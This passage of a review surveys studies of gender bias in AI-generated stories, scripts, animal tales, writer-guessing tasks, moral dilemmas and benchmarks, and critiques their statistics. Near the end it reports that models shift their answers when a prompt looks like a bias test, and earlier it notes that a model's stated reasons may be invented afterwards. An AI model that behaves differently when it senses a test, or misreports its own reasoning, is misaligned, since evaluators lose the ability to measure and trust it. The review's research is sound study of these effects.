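| Engineer | −1.27 | −1.05 | +0.22 |
| Legislator | −1.44 | −0.66 | +0.78 |

Compared with the models' direct answers, 15 of the 22 roles moved towards men in the stories and scripts, and seven moved towards women. The models had described all seven as mainly male when asked directly. Kazemi's team suggest that these roles had little room to become more male, but this does not explain why they became more female. Part of the reason may be that texts with no clear gender score 0, which pulls every average towards the middle. The stories and scripts therefore contain more men overall than the direct answers do, but differ less between roles.

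The largest change was for cooks, whose male share rose from 16 to 79 per cent in the five general-purpose models. The researchers converted average scores to these percentages, with −2 as 100 per cent male, 0 as 50 and +2 as 0. A figure of 79 could therefore mean 79 male and 21 female cooks in every 100 texts, or 58 male cooks, no female ones and 42 texts with no clear gender. Men far outnumber women in both cases. The Yoruba prompts also contained a mix-up between "cook" and "police officer", which may have raised the male share if the researchers kept those texts.

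### The effect of language

The shift towards men depended heavily on the language of the prompt. The table gives the male share on the same converted scale.

| Country and language | Direct answers | Written media |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
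| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |

The shifts were clear in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, but too small to distinguish from chance in Hausa and in English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria. A developer who tested these models only in English would miss most of these shifts.

The English figure for written media is 51.3 per cent for all four nationalities. Separate calculations would be unlikely to give identical results, so the researchers may have pooled the English texts. If so, the table does not show whether a character's nationality matters in English.

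The overall shift of 0.72 probably comes from the local-language texts alone. It was calculated from 37,707 responses, while the eight rows of the table cover 59,707. The gap of 22,000 exactly matches the number of texts that the five general-purpose models were meant to write in English. The paper's explanation for the gap is different, that the larger set includes multiple-choice answers. Across all 59,707 responses, the simple difference between writing and direct answers is 0.64 points.

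Kazemi and colleagues link the male shift to film and television, where men make up about three-quarters of characters. They suggest that Indian and Nigerian films supply much of the Hindi and Yoruba text that models learn from. But men also held 80.5 per cent of the working roles in a study of American family films and prime-time television, yet the models' English texts were almost evenly balanced, so male-dominated films alone cannot explain the difference between languages. Developers may have done more to reduce bias in English, although Kazemi and colleagues did not test this.

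Grammar does not explain the pattern either. Yoruba and Swahili use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and the models still wrote about more men in both. Hausa has separate pronouns and showed no clear shift, but the published Hausa prompt refers to several Nigerians working as doctors, which may have led to more texts without a single protagonist. In Hindi, the published prompt uses a grammatically masculine word for "person", which could encourage a male protagonist.

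### Instructions that went too far

The researchers also tested whether they could correct the shift by instructing the model either to balance representation across genders or not to default to a male protagonist. Both instructions overshot towards women in every model except UlizaLlama3, the one adapted for Kenya.

In GPT-5.1, the correlation between the written media and the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and −0.09 with the second. The roles people associate most with men therefore tended to get more female protagonists than other roles did.

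A likely reason for the overshoot is that a model writes each text separately, so it cannot alternate between men and women from one text to the next. The simplest way to avoid defaulting to a man in a single text is to write about a woman, and hundreds of texts written this way will be mostly about women.

A third instruction was to match each role's real demographics in the country. This avoided the overshoot but did not reliably bring the texts closer to the survey. The researchers did not try an instruction unrelated to gender, so some of the changes may come from adding any instruction.

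### How solid the gap is

The American survey had only 30 respondents, so the average score for a role could easily be off by a third of a point, which makes the American correlations imprecise. But the 0.72-point shift does not depend on the survey, because it is the difference between the models' writing and their own answers.

Scoring unclear cases as 0 does not create the shift either. When the researchers dropped 1,444 texts without an identifiable single protagonist, the shift was 0.74. How the direct answers are scored matters more. With other programs in place of GPT-4o mini, the shift was between 0.42 and 0.58. When the researchers reduced the direct answers to the same three scores as the written media, it was 0.54 and only borderline significant.

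The choice of models limits how far the result applies. GPT-5.1 was the only leading commercial model, and its shift of 0.52 was the smallest among the five general-purpose models. The two small Llama models had the largest shifts, both above 1.

The study also includes no scripts written by people. The respondents said who usually cooks, but if they had written a film about a cook, they might also have made the cook a man.

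### Animals without a gender

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), a study of animal stories, includes a comparison with human writing. The researchers gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says, "I must go to the river," and the models continued it in up to three sentences. The researchers collected 23,800 stories, using seven animals, four destinations and several randomness settings. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and was about 95 per cent accurate in a check of 200 stories.

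The animal was male in 9,673 stories and female in 513. In the other 57 per cent, the model used "it" or repeated the name of the animal. Every model wrote more males than females. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of females, at 3.8 per cent, and GPT-5.1 had the highest share of males, at 65.2 per cent.

The human stories come from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism project that Walsh also worked on. It had 1,327 people complete almost the same story, always with the river as the destination. It also recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books.

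| Source | Male | Female | Neither | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 68% |
| People, river stories | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |
| Models, river stories | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 92% |
| Models, all stories | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 95% |

Finkley and colleagues conclude that models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but that figure compares all the models' stories with only people's river stories. When only river stories are compared, the models were about five times less likely. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did, so their male bias comes from writing almost no females.

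The books have a more even balance, perhaps because authors choose their characters deliberately. Male characters still outnumber female ones in children's fiction in general. *Sixty years of gender representation in children's books* (Casey, Novick and Lourenco, 2021) examined 3,280 books published since 1960 and found that male protagonists were overrepresented even in recent years. According to Finkley and colleagues, earlier research found a stronger male bias among animal characters than among human ones.

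In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias and have almost erased female animals as a result. The study did not test this explanation, and some of its results fit better with the models following ordinary usage. The models used neutral language for birds in 96 per cent of their stories, and people also used it most often for birds. For dogs going to the river, the models used neutral language less often than people did (36 versus 43 per cent), though a general policy of avoiding gender should have affected dogs as well.

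The few female animals partly followed human stereotypes. Just over half were cats, which people also made female more often than any other animal. The destination had little effect on gender, and stories set in a kitchen had even fewer females than those set by a river.

### Why other studies find too many women

Studies of English stories about workers often find too many women rather than too many men. Chen and colleagues found this across occupations, as did van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) in *Generating the Modal Worker* and Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*. These studies used different models from each other and from the studies that found too many men, but the choice of model cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.1 has produced both results.

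For *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and two Chinese models each write 31 stories in Urdu, set in Pakistan. Each prompt gave only a title, a length and the setting. GPT-5.1 wrote 22 stories with male protagonists and seven with female ones. The models also wrote English stories for seven of the titles, and GPT-5.1's had two male and five female protagonists. Across all three models, the Urdu stories had 70 male and 19 female protagonists, while the English stories had six male and 15 female.

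This supports the idea that language matters, but the comparison is uneven because the English totals cover seven titles, while the Urdu totals cover all 31. The seven include *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *The Story of an Hour*, whose original protagonists are women. A fairer test would compare the same seven titles in both languages. Adeeba and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of titles explains part of the reversal.

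The animal stories were in English, so language cannot explain why most of their characters were male. GPT-5.1 produced about 36 male animals for every female one. GPT-4o produced 14 males for every female, but most of the workers it generated for Chen's team were female. Finkley and colleagues had expected developers to pay less attention to animals than to stories about doctors or flight attendants, where gender bias is well known. GPT-4o's results fit that expectation, but Finkley's team did not run the same story with human characters, so other differences between the prompts may also matter.

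One such difference is that Chen's prompt required the main character's full name, from which the researchers inferred gender. This rules out most neutral characters, whereas an animal can remain "it" throughout a story. Asking for a name could also change the balance between men and women, because models reuse a few names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected stories from 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. When nothing was done to reduce repetition, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, about as often as if the model chose evenly among 14 names.

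If the name a model uses most often is female, a study that requires the model to name its characters may find many women even if the model has no general tendency to write about them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not count male and female names, so this remains possible. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same list of jobs with and without a request for a name.

The wording of a prompt can affect characters' gender even when the subject stays much the same. In *Experimental Narratives* (2023), Llama 3 responded to two prompts for stories about a person who creates an artificial human. One prompt produced nine female creators and ten gender-neutral ones, while the other produced 17 female creators and two gender-neutral ones.

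Language has the most direct support of the three explanations because Kazemi's team changed the language while keeping the models and roles the same. The difference between humans and animals is large, but it comes from comparing separate studies. The effect of names is the least certain.

### Stories for sons and daughters

Counting protagonists does not show what traits a story emphasises. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for short bedtime stories. Within each comparison, the prompts differed only in whether the listener was a son or a daughter. The researchers then counted agentic and communal words in the 62,873 usable stories.

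Stories for sons contained 8.5 per cent more agentic words and 6.7 per cent fewer communal words than stories for daughters, after adjustment for the model, the country and who was telling the story. Words for assertiveness were 18.9 per cent more common, and words for sociability were 14.4 per cent less common. All 15 models with enough data showed this pattern, although the difference for Mistral 7B was too small to be certain.

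These differences match the human stereotype but would be hard to notice in a single story. In 150 words, there would be about 5.2 agentic words for a son and 4.8 for a daughter. The counts include words about every character, so an assertive word may describe a dragon instead of the hero. Muthukumarana and colleagues had no stories written by parents, so it is unclear whether people would distinguish between sons and daughters more or less than the models do.

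## How model families differ, and what training has to do with it

Whether a study finds too many women or too many men in models' writing depends partly on which models it tests. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten recent models from nine companies the same task. Some leaned towards girls, some towards boys, and half had no clear lean. But all ten followed the usual stereotypes about girls and boys most of the time.

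### Guessing who wrote a sentence

The task uses 20 pairs of short sentences written in the style of a young schoolchild, including spelling mistakes. In 17 pairs, one sentence contains a stereotype about girls and the other a stereotype about boys, such as a favourite toy that is a doll called Molly or a Superman figure. The other three pairs are controls that state the child's gender, for example by mentioning that a teacher calls the child a clever girl or a clever boy. For each of the 40 sentences, the researchers asked the model to imagine a potential writer and give a name, an age and a gender. They repeated each request ten times, using a new private chat each time so that the model had no access to its earlier answers.

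Each answer scores 1 for a girl, 0 for a boy and 0.5 for a non-binary child. The researchers then calculate an "inclusivity index" for each sentence:

index = average of |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

Suppose a model names a girl seven times and a boy three times for the sentence about the doll. The stereotypical answer is 1, so the distance is 0 for each girl and 1 for each boy, and the index is 0.3. The index is the share of answers that go against the stereotype, with a non-binary writer counting as half an answer.

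Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.311 on the feminine sentences and 0.013 on the masculine ones. With 200 answers to each set, these averages are equivalent to about 62 boys for the feminine sentences but only two or three girls for the masculine ones.

The last two columns of the table follow from the index. For Gemini, girls made up 68.9 per cent of the writers of feminine sentences and 1.3 per cent of the writers of masculine ones. The average of these figures, 35 per cent, is the overall share of girls. The difference between them, 68 percentage points, measures how strongly the model's answers follow the stereotype.

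| Model | Index, feminine | Index, masculine | *p* | Girls overall | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.158 | 0.198 | 0.600 | 52% | 64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.871 | 51% | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.065 | 0.275 | 0.034 | 61% | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.311 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 35% | 68 |
| Mistral Small 4 (Mistral) | 0.158 | 0.391 | 0.001 | 62% | 45 |
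| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.937 | 50% | 81 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.800 | 49% | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.315 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 36% | 65 |
| Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 38% | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.956 | 50% | 77 |

The *p* values come from tests of whether a model's two index values differ, which would indicate an overall lean towards girls or boys. The tests therefore do not measure how stereotyped a model is. Grok shows no such lean but has the largest stereotype gap of the ten models, because it gave nearly every feminine sentence to a girl and nearly every masculine one to a boy.

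The control sentences inflate the gap somewhat because they state the writer's gender. But even if all of Mistral's counter-stereotypical answers came from the other 17 pairs, its gap on those pairs would still be 35 points. Bolzoni and Capraro did not give the task to people, so it is unclear whether an 84-point gap is larger than the human one.

Five of the ten asymmetries are significant at the 5 per cent level, but the paper does not correct for running ten tests. If no model had a real asymmetry, ten tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40 per cent of the time. Only Gemini and Mistral pass the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to give 0.005. Under the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which accepts a small share of false positives, DeepSeek and Qwen also pass, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still does not.

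Sonnet's result also loses significance when the researchers leave out the three control pairs (*p* = 0.070). This is odd, because correct answers to the controls would add no asymmetry, so removing them should have made the result slightly clearer. The published figures are consistent with Sonnet naming a girl almost every time for one of the three control sentences that say the person is a boy. Mistral's result remains significant without the controls (*p* = 0.007).

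Gemini and Mistral leaned in opposite directions on the same task. However, the researchers used Mistral's model through its programming interface and the other nine through the companies' websites or apps. Companies can add their own instructions to a consumer app, so some of the differences may come from the app instead of the model.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5

The sentences come from *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024), which tested them on three OpenAI models. All three attributed masculine sentences to girls far more often than feminine sentences to boys. GPT-3.5 always attributed the sentence to a girl when the child wanted to be a firefighter or practised football with a cousin called Michael. It did so in nine of ten answers when the child had drawn a self-portrait of a boy.

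| Model | Index, feminine | Index, masculine | Girls overall | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 | 74% | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 | 63% | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 | 61% | 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 50% | 81 |

The early results look stronger than they are because Fulgu and Capraro appear to have treated all 200 answers in each set as independent, although the ten answers to each sentence tend to be alike. The 2026 study compares sentences rather than individual answers. Applying that method to the averages published in 2024 lowers GPT-4o's *t* statistic from 6.9 to about 2.8, which is still significant, so the older GPT models did lean towards girls.

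Among the newer models, only Mistral Small 4 clearly shows this lean, though Sonnet 4.6 may as well. GPT-5.5 does not. *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Capraro had expected such changes and warned against reading the 2024 paper as describing today's models.

All four GPT models gave at least 90 per cent of the feminine sentences to girls. Later models gave more of the masculine sentences to boys, which removed the overall lean towards girls but nearly doubled the stereotype gap. A developer who measured only the balance of girls and boys would see steady progress and miss the increase in stereotyping.

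### Whether a family is a stable unit

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 were released four months apart by the same company. Sonnet leaned towards girls, with an asymmetry of 0.21, and Fable did not, with an asymmetry of 0.005. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could plausibly produce a difference of that size with only 20 sentences in each set, so these results don't establish that the two models differ.

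Sonnet and Fable differ much more clearly in the second half of Bolzoni and Capraro's study. The researchers asked each model to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They asked each of the four versions 50 times. Sonnet answered 7 every time for three versions, but averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman. Fable's averages were between 4.79 and 5.10 for all four.

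Microsoft's Copilot runs on a model from the GPT-5 family but behaved quite unlike GPT-5.5. Copilot answered 1 to every question, while GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Microsoft does not disclose which version Copilot uses, so the difference could come from the version, Microsoft's instructions or both.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to pick boys as the writers of children's sentences, while the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote mostly about women when asked for stories about workers. Google may have changed how it trains its models, or Gemini may treat children and working adults differently. Nobody appears to have given both tasks to the same Gemini model, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

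Mistral models come closest to showing a consistent family pattern. They had the weakest stereotypes in the free-association network, the emotions they attributed to people differed least by gender, and Mistral Small 4 has the smallest stereotype gap in the table above. But the pattern doesn't hold for occupations, where Mistral 7B is among the most stereotyped models in the GenderBench tests described below.

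Switching on reasoning removed most of the gender stereotypes that Claude Opus 4.1 showed when sorting words, so results can differ even within a single model. It is therefore safest to attach a result to an exact model, setting and task. *Gender Representation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that gender bias varies with the language, the model and the kind of stereotype.

Results also become outdated quickly. The newest model in these comparisons is Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, so the results do not cover models released since July.

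### Violence against women and men

Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman: Grok, Gemini, GPT-5.5, Qwen and both Claude models. The average gap across all ten was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern in 2024. It strongly disagreed with abusing a woman whenever it answered, but averaged 4.2 for abusing a man, and its ratings for torture did not differ significantly by sex. When Fulgu and Capraro asked it to rank the acts directly, it ranked them mainly by severity and treated the sexes alike.

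Fulgu and Capraro took the contrast between abuse and torture as a sign that post-training had made GPT-4 sensitive to topics in the debate about gender equality. Only Grok and Sonnet 4.6 clearly show the same contrast. GPT-5.5 and Qwen have large gaps for both acts, and Mistral has a significant gap only for torture.

Some of the statistically significant gaps are tiny. Fable's ratings for torture were 5.00 for a woman and 5.10 for a man, which is significant (*p* = 0.022) only because its answers hardly varied. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot answered 1 to every question and DeepSeek answered 7. Because these answers are at the ends of the scale, they could not show a gap, and the three models may still distinguish between women and men in a less extreme dilemma.

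Fable refused to answer 16 times and Gemini eight times, always when the victim was a woman. Because the analysis excludes refusals, the ratings probably understate how differently these two models treat the two cases.

People also tend to protect women in such dilemmas. In a 2016 study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, which Bolzoni and Capraro cite, participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman to save others. The six models therefore show the same tendency as people, but its relative strength is harder to judge because no human sample answered the same questions. GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Qwen show gaps of five or six points on a seven-point scale. Gaps that large would be remarkable in people, but each comes from one model answering the same question 50 times, not from 50 individuals with different views.

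On more ordinary conflicts, the model families agree. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 pairs of requests for advice from someone who had behaved badly, such as a beekeeper who secretly spent the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar. In conflicts between partners, all ten models put the whole blame on the writer more often when he was a man. The difference averaged 23 percentage points and ranged from 7.5 for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

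In these pairs, changing the writer's gender also changed the victim from a boyfriend to a girlfriend. In conflicts outside relationships, where only the writer's gender changed, the difference was about 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten models, also scored all the replies. The replies included references to a boyfriend or girlfriend, so the model's biases may have affected the scores.

### Similar profiles, different scores

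In *GenderBench*, Pikuliak (2025) reported a "striking convergence" between 12 models from six companies, almost the opposite of Bolzoni and Capraro's conclusion. The benchmark has 14 tests with 60,469 prompts, on topics including hiring, medical questions, relationship disputes and fiction. The table gives the lowest and highest scores on some of its 19 measures, where 0 means no bias.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
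|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped gender of characters with a given job | 0.57 (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.84 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Saying that men or women are likelier to make a stereotyped statement | 0.11 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.69 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Taking one gender's side in couples' disputes | 0.13 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.63 (Gemma 2 27B) |
| Stereotyped answers when the text gives no answer | 0.00 (GPT-4o) | 0.24 (Mistral 7B) |
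| Difference in hiring rates | 0.00 (several models) | 0.03 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Average of all 19 measures | 0.13 (two Gemini models) | 0.17 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The claim of convergence rests mainly on high correlations between the models' scores across the 19 measures. These correlations are high whenever the models score low on the same measures and high on the same others. All 12 models scored close to zero on hiring and well above zero on characters with jobs, which raises the correlations even though their scores on the stereotyped statements differ by a factor of six. The averages also hide these differences. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest score on two measures in the table and the highest on another, but its average of 0.14 is unremarkable.

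The findings of GenderBench and the 2026 study are therefore compatible. Models tend to show bias on the same tasks, but the size of the bias on a given task varies a lot between models. The two studies also tested models at different times, Pikuliak in March 2025 and Bolzoni and Capraro mostly in May 2026. Pikuliak planned to keep adding new models, but the list of reports on GenderBench's website ends in May 2025.

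The models Pikuliak tested generally favoured women. They created more female characters, sided with women more often in couples' disputes and gave women a slight advantage in some decisions. The male characters they created mostly had stereotypically male jobs or traits.

### Larger models

Bigger models are usually more capable, but on some measures they are also more stereotyped. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models from six families in 30 European languages, using about 71,000 sentences on 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men. For the stereotype that women are neat, one sentence is "I vacuumed the entire house", followed by "he said" or "she said". In languages such as Polish, the verb itself can show the speaker's gender.

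The researchers did not ask the models any questions. They calculated how probable each model found the two versions of a sentence and turned this into a masculine rate, which is 0.5 when the versions are equally probable. Models often prefer masculine forms in general because these are more common in text, so the final score compares two sets of sentences:

stereotype rate = masculine rate for stereotypes about men ÷ masculine rate for stereotypes about women

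If the rates were 0.60 and 0.50, the score would be 1.2. A score of 1 means no stereotyping, and a score below 1 means the stereotypes are reversed.

A small departure from 1 can reflect a considerable difference in probability, because the method averages over every word in the sentence. Suppose a model gives "he" twice the probability of "she" at the end of a ten-word sentence, and the other words are equally probable in both versions. The masculine rate is then only 0.52.

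The strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. People associate communal traits such as empathy with women and agentic traits such as leadership with men, so the direction matches human stereotypes. But Rowe and colleagues collected no human ratings, and because they started from English sentences, the test may miss stereotypes specific to other countries.

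Three of the 16 stereotypes were absent or reversed in most languages: that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. The exceptions included Slovenian, in which the models did associate weakness with women. In GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, Rowe suggests that texts often sexualise women, which could lead models to associate sentences about sex with women, whoever is speaking. Texts may also mention physical weakness more often in connection with men, because people associate physical strength with men. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

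Stereotyping increased with model size in every family. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which the researchers tested from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), nearly every stereotype grew stronger apart from the three weak ones. Rowe and colleagues reason that stereotypes are complicated patterns in text, which larger models are better at learning. The models also showed stronger stereotypes in the languages they officially support, which fits this explanation.

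A stronger association in a model's probabilities does not always lead to more stereotyped writing. In GenderBench, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 scored almost the same for stereotyped characters (0.60 and 0.59). Chen's stories about workers show no trend with size either. Kendall's τ between Gemma 2's ranking of jobs from female to male and people's ratings was 0.74 for the 2-billion version, 0.69 for the 9-billion and 0.72 for the 27-billion. Size seems to affect how well a model learns the stereotypes more than how much they appear in its stories.

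### Before and after post-training

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether post-training explains the large number of women in models' stories. They collected 75 story openings for each of 106 jobs from each of ten models. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the main characters in 35 jobs, and men did so in only five. Averaged over all the jobs, the share of men in each model's stories was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the workforce and 19 to 35 points below people's ratings of how masculine the jobs are.

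The ranking of jobs was still close to the human one. Adding women to every job can leave the order unchanged. For all ten models, the ranking matched people's ratings better than it matched labour statistics, although the difference was small for GPT-4o (τ = 0.57 for ratings and 0.54 for statistics).

To test the role of post-training, Chen's team compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that had none. Men were the main characters in 82 per cent of GPT-2 XL's stories. The team took this as confirmation that post-training produced the surplus of women, but it compared different models rather than one model before and after post-training. GPT-4o is also far larger than GPT-2 XL and learned from different text. In addition, the prompt is a request for a story, and a model without post-training continues the text of such a request instead of carrying it out.

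Gadhia and colleagues provide a better test because they followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through every stage of training. Post-training roughly tripled the odds that a character was female. But in a preliminary check of 84 jobs, the base model already wrote a higher share of women than the American workforce has in nearly every job.

Some of the increase after the first stage may come from a change of prompt. The base model cannot follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a first-person description to continue, while they instructed the later versions to write about a person. The odds kept rising across the later versions, which shared a prompt, but the margins of error overlap widely (1.65 to 4.65 times the base model's odds after the second stage, for example), so these later rises could be chance.

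Post-training left the differences between jobs largely in place. Across all stages combined, the odds that a secretary was female were about eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of the odds for an artist. This agrees with the EuroGEST results, in which post-trained models were sometimes more stereotyped than their base versions. Similarly, in the ratings of physical descriptions, post-training moved models' answers closer to people's without generally improving the ranking.

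### Overcorrection and its rivals

Fulgu and Capraro proposed that the lean towards women is an overcorrection. Companies hire people to grade a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answer the graders prefer. If graders welcome answers about girls who play football but pay less attention to ones about boys who do ballet, the model learns to put girls in masculine roles but not boys in feminine ones. The 2024 results fit this pattern, and GPT-3.5 sometimes mentioned diversity when the researchers asked why it had chosen a girl. Those replies are weak evidence, since a model's account of its own answer may be made up afterwards.

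Pikuliak describes how overcorrection could happen without anyone intending it. Training evaluates answers to individual prompts, not the balance across thousands of them. A story about a female engineer is unobjectionable on its own, so the shift to mostly female engineers goes undetected. Kazemi's team saw a similar effect from instructions, when models told to avoid defaulting to men produced too many women.

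The explanation does not easily account for Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. Their developers post-trained them too, yet they gave feminine sentences to boys more often than masculine sentences to girls. Developers may have different priorities, or may have adjusted their methods after earlier models leaned too far towards women. But if the explanation can fit a lean in either direction, it no longer predicts much. Outsiders also cannot check what the graders rewarded.

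The base model's training text is another possible source. *How far can bias go?* (2024) searched the training text of an earlier OLMo model for sentences that mention both a gender and one of 220 jobs. According to Gadhia and colleagues, it found that the base model amplified the biases in that text, and that post-training reduced the imbalance but kept the stereotypes. The base version of OLMo 3, by contrast, already leaned towards women. This could be because recent training text includes more writing by chatbots, which would pass an earlier model's lean on to a new one. Pikuliak notes that developers sometimes train on competitors' outputs, though nobody has traced OLMo 3's lean to such text.

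The example answers used in post-training do not obviously explain the lean toward women. Gadhia and colleagues counted the gendered words in OLMo 3's examples and found only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones. Where the examples mentioned the 15 jobs, the workers were mostly men, so simple imitation would have produced more men in those jobs.

Training examples can still have side effects that counting words would not reveal. Kazemi and colleagues found one exception to the general shift towards men in stories and scripts, UlizaLlama3, the version of Llama adapted for Kenya. Its developers had trained it on conversations that came mainly from pregnant women and new mothers. A Nigerian model with the same underlying design and similar adaptation shifted strongly towards men. The topic of the training data may have been enough to change the gender of UlizaLlama3's characters, without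 any attempt to promote women. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of only two models cannot confirm it.

Post-training might also exaggerate a lean towards one gender by making a model's answers more uniform. If a base model writes a woman 60 per cent of the time, a version that nearly always gives its most likely answer will write one almost every time. There is little evidence of this in OLMo 3, whose later versions predicted each next word with slightly less certainty than the base model did. But that measure covers every word in the story, and the choice of a character's gender may have become more uniform even if the rest of the writing did not.

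Post-training probably adds women to the stories that at least some models write. The best evidence is from OLMo 3, although it is a small model and the test covered 15 jobs in English. To find out whether post-training has the same effect on GPT, Gemini or Claude, researchers would need to give each model the same prompts before and after post-training, but the companies do not publish the earlier versions. Calling the effect an overcorrection also assumes that developers were trying to correct a male bias.

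## Whether the different tests agree, and how stable their results are

Researchers often use a single test to conclude that one model is more stereotyped than another, or more stereotyped than people. That conclusion is sound only if the test gives similar results when repeated or reworded, ranks models in a similar order to other tests, and predicts what a model does in ordinary use. A questionnaire could produce stable scores that don't predict how a model writes. Current tests are only partly stable, and there is little evidence that they rank models in a similar order or predict behaviour.

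### Rewording the prompt

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, examined whether models answer differently when a prompt resembles a bias test. They gave six open models short texts about a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probability each model assigned to "he", "she" and "they". The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and whether they contained an instruction or were just text to continue.

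They measured how far the probabilities moved between two prompts:

distance = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

Suppose one prompt gives "he" 95 per cent and "they" 5 per cent, and a reworded version gives them 55 and 45 per cent. The distance between the two results is ½ × (0.40 + 0 + 0.40) = 0.40, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change).

For most of the models, the distance averaged about 0.5. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction, though it hardly changed the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that looked more like bias tests made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. A distance of 0.5 means that half of the probability moved, although Gao and Kreiss interpret it as a change of pronoun in about half of the cases. In the example above, 40 per cent of the probability moves, but "he" is still the most likely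 pronoun.

Some of these changes also did more than reword the prompt. Asking for the first "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind is a different question from asking for the first "word". In the published multiple-choice prompts, the version that mentions pronouns has "they" as an option where the other version has "she", which alone could make "they" a more common answer.

A second experiment avoids these problems. Gao and Kreiss used an existing adaptation of the Word Embedding Association Test for models that follow instructions, with questions such as whether women or men prefer to study a certain subject. They added only the words "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of each prompt and ran the test on Flan-T5, an older family of Google models. The table shows the scores for two sets of items, first without the added words and then with them. Higher scores are more stereotypical.

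| Model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 0.40 → 0.07 | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.42 → −0.10 | 0.35 → −0.14 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.85 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.12 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.80 → 0.19 | 0.78 → 0.17 |

Three words eliminated most of the measured stereotype and reversed it in one model. The ranking of the models changed much less, with only the two smallest swapping places. This is weak evidence that rankings are generally more stable than scores, because it comes from four models in one family.

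The lower scores do not necessarily mean more balanced answers, because the answers also became less varied. The entropy for the XXL model on the first set fell from 0.96 to 0.35. If the model had two possible answers and the entropy is in bits, this is equivalent to going from a 62–38 split to a 93–7 split. A model that gives almost the same answer to every question gets a low score because it hardly distinguishes between the subjects, just as a model that gives every word to Ben scores 0 on the word-sorting test.

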